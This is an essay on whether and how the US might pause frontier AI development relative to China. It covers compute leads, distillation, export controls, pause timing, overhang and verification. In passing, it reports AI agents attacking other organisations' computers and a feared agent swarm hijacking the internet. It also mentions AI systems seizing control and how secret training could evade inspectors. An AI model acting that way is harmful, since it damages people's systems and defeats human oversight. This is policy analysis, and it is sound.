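The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated the lead from computing power instead. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The remaining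 6.5 months is close to Epoch's average, which gives both estimates some support, though they are rough and could agree by chance. The evidence on distillation is scarce, and IFP relied partly on experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

IFP's figures imply a rule of thumb that each doubling of a compute advantage adds about 3.25 months to a lead. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so the lead depends on how many times the smaller side's compute would have to double to match the larger side's. A sixteenfold gap is four doublings. Distillation is worth 6.5 months, or two doublings. This agrees with 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which compares distillation's effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

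The compute ratio is uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the American advantage at about five to one, which by the same rule would be worth only 7.5 months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses nine to one for the two countries as a whole. But both countries divide their chips among many companies, so Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute. Parrack estimates that when both labs' models are equally capable, 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of the compute ratio.

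By that rule, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with under a third of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute as the Chinese lab, it would still do research about 1.4 times as fast. Parrack concludes that America's real advantage is its stock of chips rather than its few months' lead in models, because it could spend some of those months on safety and regain them later. Its larger stock of chips would also let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers as China, even if their models were equally good.

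### Drafting

Drafting is the faster or cheaper progress a follower makes by copying, buying or learning from what the leader has already done. ChinaTalk takes the word from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind and needs less effort to keep up. Distillation is one form of drafting. Chinese labs can also adopt methods that American labs have shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. Researchers read each other's blog posts, and spies may steal secrets or whole models.

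Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains why distillation saves so much compute. American developers now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems and learns by trial and error. A Chinese lab can skip much of this by training on the solutions American models produce. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The experiment doesn't show how much distillation would improve a leading model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

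Other observers think people exaggerate the effect of distillation. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* makes a similar case, citing original Chinese research that American scientists recognise. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese ingenuity closes the gap, because labs with more compute can run more experiments and useful discoveries spread in both directions.

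There may soon be better evidence of how much distillation helps Chinese labs keep up. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways round them. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, distillation was probably important. But the American government tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time, so the two effects will be hard to separate. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder banned its AI division from distilling outside models, partly because he thought that copying could close the gap but would make it hard to overtake. If ByteDance keeps up with its Chinese rivals anyway, that would support the sceptics' view that distillation isn't that important.

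### What slowing down would cost the leader

If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, an American slowdown would also slow China. Suppose distillation and similar methods put Chinese labs six months ahead of where they would otherwise be. ChinaTalk argues that if American labs held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap in actual capability might barely change. Such delays would not count as pacing, because American capabilities would keep growing inside the labs.

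A complete stop is harder to judge, partly because "seven months behind" measures how long ago American labs were at the level Chinese labs have now reached. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level. On IFP's figures, Chinese labs working alone would be 13 months behind. If American labs stopped today, Chinese labs might therefore need up to 13 months to match them, or less if they kept learning from existing American models. The lead would last about seven to 13 months, assuming that Chinese compute kept growing as before.

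A partial slowdown would cost less. By the same rule of thumb, American labs that permanently halved the compute they used for development would lose about 3.25 months of their lead, once and not every year. ChinaTalk's author expects limits on compute, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, to use up a good part of the American lead without losing it. This would make it possible for Washington to slow its own companies without first getting an agreement from Beijing. (Whether it should spend the lead now or save it for later is a separate question.)

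Parrack lists two objections that could undermine such estimates. China might pool its compute in a single national project while American labs kept theirs separate. If America had nine times China's compute, an American lab would need more than a ninth of the American total to stay ahead of that project. The Hindustan Times article reports that each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, but those companies also need chips to serve customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls hamper a whole industry more than they hamper any single training run. A country short of chips could therefore build one impressive model, even if it could not run many copies.

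The other objection is that export controls might fail while America slows down. If Chinese labs quadrupled their compute relative to American labs, they would gain about 6.5 months by IFP's arithmetic, as much as they are supposed to gain from distillation. This objection is serious because a slowdown lasting years would give China more time to obtain chips or learn to make them.

Recursive self-improvement could also make all these numbers too optimistic, because they rest on past relations between compute and progress. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a lab that falls a few months behind may fall further behind every month because its rival has better models. Efforts to protect the lead weaken one argument for slowing down. The more successfully American labs stop China from drafting behind them, the larger their lead will probably be, but the less an American slowdown will hold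 China back.

### Export controls as leverage

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent them in data centres abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented American chips and take it home. The US government therefore has something that Chinese developers badly want, though it has often been slow to control access to it.

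Washington could use its control over chip sales to keep its lead or to win a concession from Beijing, but the two aims conflict. If Beijing believes the controls will stay whatever it does, they give it no reason to accept a pause. If Washington lifts them, it gives up some of its lead and cannot take back the chips sold. China could then observe the pause for a while and resume from a stronger position.

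Renting compute partly avoids this commitment problem. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that rewards work best when they are continuing and depend on good behaviour. Access to American chips in a foreign data centre meets both requirements, because the supplier can cut it off if China breaks the pause. But China would keep anything it had already trained there, and Beijing might not want its AI industry to depend on access that Washington could end.

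It is hard to tell how much pressure the controls exert, because both governments have reason to bluff. In January 2026 Washington approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, and Beijing told its companies to hold off. The historian Chris Miller, quoted in TIME, says that China has an incentive to appear to be blocking the chips, both to make its companies buy Chinese ones and to persuade Washington that it does not need American ones. McGuire argues in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the controls are working, since DeepSeek, in its own technical paper, compares its new model to American models that were about half a year old. If he is right, Beijing's indifference is at least partly feigned. The leverage will not last forever, though, because DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

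American officials have also threatened sanctions over distillation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes meetings in July 2026 at which they complained to Chinese regulators, who made no concrete commitments. On 16 November, two days before a summit in Shenzhen, Washington announced further limits on China's access to chips. American officials threatened the sanctions over covert copying on an industrial scale, which China could stop without slowing its AI development.

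### Threats of sabotage

States that are behind in the race also have leverage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in it.

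If the threat is credible, it reduces what a country can expect to gain by racing. In the earlier payoff example, this means a smaller prize, which makes a pause easier. The threat may also ease the commitment problem, because a laggard that can stop the leader later has less need to act now. But this works only while the leader remains vulnerable. If the laggard thinks it will soon lose its chance to attack, it has a reason to attack immediately.

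One proposed remedy is for the United States to reassure China by leaving its AI infrastructure open to attack. Mueller, who attributes the idea to Hendrycks and his co-authors, sees practical difficulties. American AI infrastructure is vast, much of it has backups, and most of it belongs to several private companies. Its owners also have good reasons to protect it from attackers other than China.

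The threat of retaliation may not prevent an attack either. It deters a large, obvious strike better than a covert one, because the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to blame. Mueller adds that a state losing the race might welcome retaliation in kind, since damaging a rival's better AI programme could be worth the damage to its own.

He also questions whether Beijing would want to attack. Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. If so, sabotage would destroy something they hoped to exploit. Drafting would therefore give China a reason to leave American AI projects alone, and American companies would weaken that reason by cutting off access to their models.

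Fearon's chapter implies that neither country has much reason to attack in desperation, since a nuclear-armed state could resist coercion by a rival with AGI. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state might feel forced to strike first if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Both can be right, because a frightened government might believe this even if AGI did not make it possible. Mueller thinks such beliefs matter more for stability than the technology does.

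A state that threatens sabotage to obtain a pause also has to decide which development would justify an attack. This is hard because AI models improve gradually and outsiders cannot easily see how far a project has got. The state must then convince its rival that it will not attack if the rival stops, because a government that expects an attack either way has little reason to stop.

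## Is it better to pause early or late?

A leader that slows down alone can do so only for about as long as its lead lasts, so it has to choose when to use that time. Two governments that pause together may face a similar choice, because companies and voters might tolerate a halt only for a limited time. Some people who favor a pause at some point want it as soon as possible, while others want to wait until AI is close to being dangerous.

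### The case for waiting

A pause is useful only if people can make use of the time, and Amodei thinks there was little they could have done with it in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares slowing down to work on their alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can study real misbehaviour in today's models, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He also thinks little time is left. OpenAI agents have attacked other organisations' computers, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of similar but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

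This explains why 2026 is a better time to slow down than 2023, but not why it is better than 2028, when models will presumably teach researchers even more.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it and use its help, so he expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. A pause would therefore achieve the most just after AGI becomes possible. In some of his scenarios, it is better to speed up development beforehand to reach that stage sooner.

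A simpler version of his model shows what he is trading off. People alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing ageing. Launching it carries a risk p of killing everyone, which falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. Waiting lowers that risk, but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

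t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research halves it every year, the best delay is about 2.6 years. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, 1.3 years is enough. If it cuts the risk by only 10% a year, waiting buys so little that the best delay is about eight months.

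These delays are short partly because the model counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept much longer delays. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom also assumes the burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, giving plausible reasons for it but no data.

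### Slack

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, gives a different reason for waiting in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He argues that progress will become far faster once AI can automate AI research, and that the most serious dangers, such as AI systems seizing control, will arise at about the same time. Six months of safety work at that stage, instead of two, could make an enormous difference. But a leader has limited time for precautions before a rival overtakes it, and if it pauses early and alone, it uses up that time before the stage when it would be most valuable.

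Shulman thinks the best outcome might be an international deal that regulates the pace of progress at that critical stage. His second choice is a race in which the leader is well ahead, and the worst outcome is a close free-for-all between companies. A voluntary early pause could push the world towards the worst outcome, because the companies most worried about the risks would stop and the least worried would gain on them. It would also use up a lot of political support that could instead help fund alignment research or bring in government supervision of the companies, and the gain in safety would be small or doubtful.

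His objection applies mainly to a pause by one side. He would look much more favourably on a binding agreement backed by all the great powers, and thinks campaigners should ask for that. He compares the choice to nuclear disarmament, where he favours agreements to cut arsenals but opposes NATO destroying all its weapons first. Campaigners should also consider that a campaign for a global pause might end up stopping only the leader in the race.

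Even a pause by one country might not reduce slack, for any of three reasons:

- The other country might go on to gain such a large lead that it has more slack than anyone had before.
- It might feel less need to hurry and pause too.
- It might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips.

Shulman accepts that all three are possible but considers the first two less likely. He sees some truth in the third, but he still expects the gap to close, and he expects the follower to slow down more early on than later, when a slowdown would matter more. The first possibility would do little to reassure the US government, since safety would then depend on what China did with its lead.

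### Spending a lead: an example

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, the average gap between American and Chinese models in recent years, and the follower would need seven months at its normal speed to reach the leader's present level. The leader then pauses for six months, makes no progress in that time, and resumes at its old speed. If the follower continues at its normal speed, the lead shrinks to one month. If the follower slows to half speed because it has nothing new to copy, the lead shrinks only to four months.

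A pause of P months reduces a lead of L months to L − fP, where f is the follower's speed during the pause as a fraction of its normal speed. Half speed is a plausible guess for China, because the Institute for Progress's estimates imply that distillation roughly halves Chinese labs' lag.

Whether the leader should spend its lead now depends on what the time would be worth later. Let k be the number of months of safety work today that equal one month at the critical stage. Let p now stand for the chance that the leader really will stop when that stage comes. Assume too that the lead doesn't change in the meantime, and that by then the follower will run at full speed. The leader can save all seven months, or spend six now and keep 7 − 6f for later. Pausing now is better if

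6 + pk(7 − 6f) > 7pk, which simplifies to pk < 1/f.

Suppose a late month is worth three early ones (k = 3). If the leader is certain to stop later (p = 1), then pk = 3 and it should wait, whether the follower moves at full or half speed. If there is only an even chance that the leader will stop, pk falls to 1.5. It should still wait if the follower would continue at full speed, but pause now if the follower would slow to half speed, which raises the threshold to 2. Nobody has measured k or p. Amodei's and Bostrom's arguments are reasons to think k is large, while most arguments for pausing early are reasons to think p is small.

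### The case for acting early

In *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), Katja Grace doubts that anyone can stop AI development at a chosen moment, because stopping takes time and the danger keeps growing in the meantime. A commenter on her post lists the steps required: years of building support, working out how to track chips, a round of negotiations that probably fails, another round, and then perhaps a start date two years away. Another replies that the US government could tell the big American labs to stop almost overnight and settle the details later, although an arrangement with China would take longer. If both are right, a late pause is more realistic for a leader acting alone than for two governments acting together, but Shulman prefers a joint pause.

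Recursive self-improvement makes delays in reaching a deal more harmful. If AI made research five times as fast, a year of negotiations would allow five years' worth of progress at the old rate. Monitoring may also get harder during that time.

There may also be no clear signal to stop. Grace thinks some existing models are already somewhat dangerous and that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are. If developers wait until they are confident of the danger, they will start the pause far too late. Bostrom's model has the same difficulty. He adds safety tests to it and concludes that a developer should use the results to decide when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance. But he assumes the tests will mostly identify clearly terrible systems and will not reliably distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% risk.

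A later pause may also face more opposition. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that companies would lobby harder to continue because human-level AI would be extremely valuable. It would also help people improve AI, so one person might do work that once took a team of experts. More people would then have to comply, and secret research would be harder to catch. Dickens also distrusts the judgement of a developer that has promised to stop only at the last minute. By then, it would have to give up certain profits to avoid an uncertain disaster, so it would be under great pressure to believe that its AI was safe.

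Dickens gives a reason to expect the opposite, which is that public anger could outweigh the industry's money if AI starts to take people's jobs. Shulman also expects more political support later, once AI has shown what it can do. So p could rise or fall with time, since the public may become more hostile to AI while the companies become more powerful.

The two sides also disagree about whether one pause would make another more likely. Grace thinks it would make a second much easier, because governments would already have the machinery and the public would know that a pause was possible. Bostrom fears that people would decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse another. Commenters on Grace's post argue about whether the Covid pandemic is a useful precedent. Governments learned a great deal about vaccines, but lockdowns also created an opposition that has since had time to organise.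 One commenter thinks there is about a 50–50 chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. The comparison with Covid is weaker because pausing AI research would disrupt daily life much less than lockdowns did, though a pause that let China catch up could also cause a backlash.

The executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US rejects trying to choose the best moment to pause. In her view, AI is already too dangerous, so the pause should come first and the technical details afterwards. She also thinks a scare will lead to a pause only if people have already heard of the idea. This is a good reason to start campaigning early, but a weaker reason to pause before agreeing on how to check compliance and when to resume.

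### Overhang

A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, because unused potential, such as idle chips or untried methods, can build up in the meantime. This unused potential is called overhang. If developers could not train larger models for five years while chips kept improving, they might make several years of progress very quickly once the pause ended. Safety researchers and the public would then have little time to adjust.

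How much overhang builds up depends on what the pause forbids. *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by the research project AI Impacts, and the LessWrong post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* discuss the inputs to AI progress. The table applies their points to a pause that covers only the largest training runs.

| Input | Does it build up? | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Yes, while factories keep making and improving them | Chipmakers invest less if AI companies buy less |
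| Methods | Yes, if research on smaller models continues | Some methods work only at large scale |
| Data | Partly, because people keep using existing models | Stronger models would have produced better data |
| Experience of very large runs | No | Engineers learn from each run how to do the next |
| Staff and investment | No, and some may leave | Skilled people are slow to return |

A commenter on the LessWrong post estimates that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause, before counting gains from better methods. That assumes a fourfold improvement every year. The comment's example is a graphics chip four times as good as its predecessor at running AI models, but the two chips came out about two years apart. At that rate, three years would bring an eightfold improvement.

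AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend that an outside event interrupted and that then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record for cars. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of extremely fast progress followed. The record still did not quite return to its old trend, and another pause came soon after. The LessWrong discussion of the study adds one weaker candidate, the growth of the US Navy between the world wars.

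So the historical record gives little reason to expect a full catch-up, but it includes few technologies that a government halted and then completely released. AI Impacts explains that temporary bans tend to last because, when the ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists and the industry has become weaker. When a ban does end, stricter rules usually replace it. So the study is better evidence that a sudden end is unlikely than that a sudden end would be harmless. AI may also be unusual. A reader of the study objects that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which will get cheaper during a pause.

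Critics of pausing can overlook how overhang also affects the earlier example. If the leader resumes at its old speed, it loses up to six months of its lead, but there is no jump. There is a jump if it catches up fully with where it would have been, but then it also regains its lead. A pause could still cause some of each harm, but not the full extent of both.

### One long pause, several short ones or a speed limit

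The danger of overhang depends partly on how long each pause lasts and what it stops. Suppose that each year of pause halves the price of compute and brings methods that make it three times as effective. With the same budget, developers could then do six times as much after a one-year pause and 216 times as much after a three-year one. Three separate one-year pauses would lead to the same total increase in three sixfold steps, with a chance to study the new models after each. These figures are upper limits, because investment would probably fall. If the pause also stopped research on methods, the increase after three years would be eightfold.

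A long pause gives governments time to build institutions and leaves followers with nothing new to copy. Bostrom worries that it could become a permanent ban, whereas a pause by a leader acting alone ends when a competitor catches up. Under his assumptions, most of a long pause also comes after safety research has slowed down again.

Holden Karnofsky proposes repeated pauses in *We're not ready*. Developers would resume when they could see how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and stop again before going beyond that point. He thinks this could plausibly go on for decades. The timing of each pause would depend on evidence instead of a fixed schedule, but the parties would have to agree repeatedly on what the evidence meant, and each restart would give someone a chance to gain an advantage before the next pause.

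A cap on the rate of progress avoids the restarts. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually, which would release less pent-up progress than a ceiling that suddenly disappears. Past estimates from Epoch AI suggest that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better methods have made compute about three times as effective each year. Together, these multiply effective compute by roughly 13.5 a year. If governments froze the compute used in training runs and methods kept improving at the same rate, five years' worth of progress at that combined rate would take about 12 years. If they let training compute double every year, it would take a little over seven. The real slowdown might be greater, because researchers need compute to test new methods, or smaller, if AI systems learned to find better methods themselves.

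If the follower continues at full speed, the leader loses six months of its lead whether it caps its own speed at half for a year, halts once for six months, or halts three times for two months each. But under the cap the leader keeps producing new models, which gives the follower more to copy unless the leader keeps them in-house.

### What would settle the dispute

The value of waiting to pause depends on how much more a safety researcher learns from a month with a stronger model. Developers could measure this roughly by comparing what outside researchers achieved in the same amount of time with successive generations of models. Rapidly growing gains would support saving a lead for a later pause. If the gains have levelled off, Amodei's argument against a pause in 2023 is no longer a reason to wait.

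How much the leader loses by pausing early and alone depends on how fast the follower moves when it has nothing new to copy. The closer Chinese labs stay to their old speed under the new restrictions on distillation, the stronger Shulman's objection becomes.

A late pause, whether by one country or both, also needs a warning early enough to act on. Evaluators could check whether their tests predict dangerous behaviour before it happens, and governments could rehearse stopping their largest training runs to find out how long it takes. If warnings usually left less time than that, waiting for one would amount to not pausing at all. It is harder to predict whether a first pause would make a second more likely and how much progress would jump when the first ended. A short trial would provide some evidence on both, but a two-month halt would build up too little overhang to show how large the jump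 would be after a two-year pause.

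## When can a pause be verified?

Even a short trial halt would need verification, a way for parties to check that the others are keeping an agreement. Governments have argued about verification for a century, often because they feared that foreign inspectors would see too much.

### Transparency and security

Two states that build up their forces in step may end up much poorer and no safer, and in 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries. Yet states rarely agree to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors learn more than whether anyone is cheating. A visit that confirms a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain the refusals, because a state could dispel that fear by letting its rival's inspectors go wherever they liked.

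Monitoring under a deal must therefore catch cheating often enough to deter it (transparency), without revealing so much that the inspecting side would do better by attacking or arming (security). Sometimes the least monitoring that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, so they can't make a deal even though both would gain from one.

In a simplified form of Coe and Vaynman's model, a state will not cheat in secret as long as

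(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding the race, G is what a side gains if its attempt succeeds, and k is the cost of an attempt. With illustrative values of λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 80 and k = 2, monitors must catch at least 22% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If an attempt is twice as likely to succeed within one period (λ = 0.2), they must catch at least 62.5%.

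Suppose that any inspection good enough to catch more than half of attempts would expose the inspected side to attack. Inspection that catches between 22% and 50% of attempts would then work in the slow case, but in the fast case no level of inspection is both good enough and safe enough. Recursive self-improvement would make the AI race more like the fast case, since a secret project could produce an advantage sooner.

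The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by increasing the monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. However, the model assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state could be punished even if it complied.

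### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman say arms control is exceedingly rare, but they do not count agreements. They test their theory on three rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Captured recordings show Saddam Hussein's officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They had reason to worry, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

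Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could hardly miss it. They might miss a small breach of the tonnage limits, but that mattered little. Limits on aircraft and armies were harder to verify, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors had managed to check aircraft and armies in defeated Germany, but Britain would not admit them to its own territory because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want other countries to find out.

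During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own. An exception was the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to evade satellites. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in American factories on those terms. They later proposed access to one production site, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The negotiators knew this system might miss some violations, but both governments judged it good enough and much safer than the first proposal.

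### The dead zone

Whether inspections are tolerable depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies, looking at how easily an outsider can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armies and businesses use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses look alike, but a close look exposes many other secrets if the technology is widely used.

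| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since 1970 and early satellites. States limited both. | Warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. States often agreed limits and relied on spies or restricted inspections. |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear and chemical technology. States accepted intrusive inspections or banned only what was easy to see. | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

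Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the dead zone. Of the five technologies in it, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and that agreement has serious verification problems. Their results also qualify the claim that arms control is rare. States have agreed to limit many kinds of weapon, but usually only the parts they could check easily or safely.

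A technology can move into the dead zone. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials thought they could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. During the 1970s spacecraft became more manoeuvrable, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armies and businesses also came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the information revealed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

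Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because the same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and inspectors would need access to its inner workings to tell which. In a later chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. Nuclear inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but mentioned no wider danger to national security. An inspector with access to a leading AI model could learn much more than a nuclear inspector does.

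This argument is strong against a ban on military AI but weaker against a pause. A halt to all training above a certain size applies to civilian and military models alike, so inspectors don't have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar idea for the 1930s, when the great powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles instead of only tanks. That would have been easier to verify, but it would have done too much harm to the civilian economy. A pause would also harm the civilian economy, but less so if people could keep using existing models. Inspectors would then have to distinguish training a new model from using an old one.

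### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe think controlling AI itself is hopeless, so they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable. Members might have to put a digital watermark in military systems, run them on separate hardware or keep them on isolated networks. They would audit each other and deny advanced military AI to countries that refused the rules.

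Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments also buy a lot of AI and could insist on certified products.

Members of the cartel would go on competing rather than pause. Vaynman and Volpe say it could work only if cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage and if the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. Many people who want a pause believe neither condition holds. The proposal is still relevant because it would get states and companies used to auditing each other, and because Vaynman and Volpe think time to set it up is running out. As armies and businesses build AI more deeply into their other systems, it becomes harder to separate AI from those systems.

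They dismiss control by a single dominant country because, they say, AI has no choke points like those of technologies that depend on specialised factories. This is doubtful, since very few factories make advanced chips. They cite DeepSeek's success, which shows that American export controls are leaky, but during a pause the American and Chinese governments would both be trying to make the controls work.

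### What inspectors could see

Large data centres are the easiest places to monitor. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, monitors outside a data centre could get some clues from its power draw, heat and network traffic. They could probably tell that a large site was busy, but could not be sure what it was doing. Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

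Outside monitors also need to know where to look. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that secret data centres would be hard to find and recommends tracking the chips instead. A registry could record each chip's owner and location from the factory onward, and inspectors could visit to count the chips. A count reveals little about how owners use their chips, so it poses little security risk but also cannot show whether anyone is breaking a pause. A registry would also miss chips that buyers acquired before it began, including smuggled ones.

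Inspectors need closer access to the chips to distinguish training from ordinary use. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a finished model can answer questions on a small group of them. One option in the draft treaty is therefore to limit how fast chips can communicate, which would hamper large training runs but allow existing services to run. Another option is to limit the numerical precision of chips' calculations, to separate AI from other kinds of computing.

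Like the missile sensor, a limit on connections appeals because it lets inspectors check one thing without reading the model or the customers' data. But training is becoming harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, which now takes up much of American developers' compute, a model spends a lot of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. And the more closely chips at different sites can work together, the less inspectors learn from the size of any one site.

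Staff may know about projects that nobody has declared. Outsiders learned of most of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected because of a family dispute. A treaty can't rely on such lucky defections, but it could provide for interviews and protect people who report violations. A lack of reports would not prove compliance, especially in a country that punishes leaks. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States wanted inspections because it thought its openness put it at a disadvantage to the Soviet Union, which resisted them. Washington and Beijing could easily have the same argument. Staff can also preserve part of a programme after it has stopped, as Iraq's weapons experts did.

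Evaluators working inside a company, as several developers have now promised to allow, could learn the most. They could find out which models the company is training, how much of its research is done by AI, and whether it follows its own safety rules. They would also be exposed to its most valuable secrets. A foreign government would have to trust them to report violations, and the host government would have to trust them to report nothing else. Coe and Vaynman think such a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets, but the UN's inspectors in Iraq were supposed to do this and failed.

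Sinha doubts that the evaluators would be independent enough even within one country. A bank examiner works for the regulator, but the company would invite these evaluators, sign their contracts and keep a narrow power to redact their reports. The investor David Sacks, whom Sinha cites, notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Governments therefore have reason to appoint and pay the evaluators themselves. Access could still help if they don't, because even a friendly evaluator may notice a large undeclared project.

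Markets provide a further check. Stafford and Trager observe that a leader can probably hide its research only if it does not turn the results into products. A company that secretly broke a pause would therefore have to forgo sales, at least for a while. But losing sales is a weak deterrent if the company wants the secret model mainly to help build the next one.

### Why a speed limit is harder to check

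Dario Amodei wants to limit the rate of recursive self-improvement and cites SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped long-range missiles, as a precedent. Sinha replies that satellites could count missiles (though not the warheads inside them), but no one can count a rate of self-improvement.

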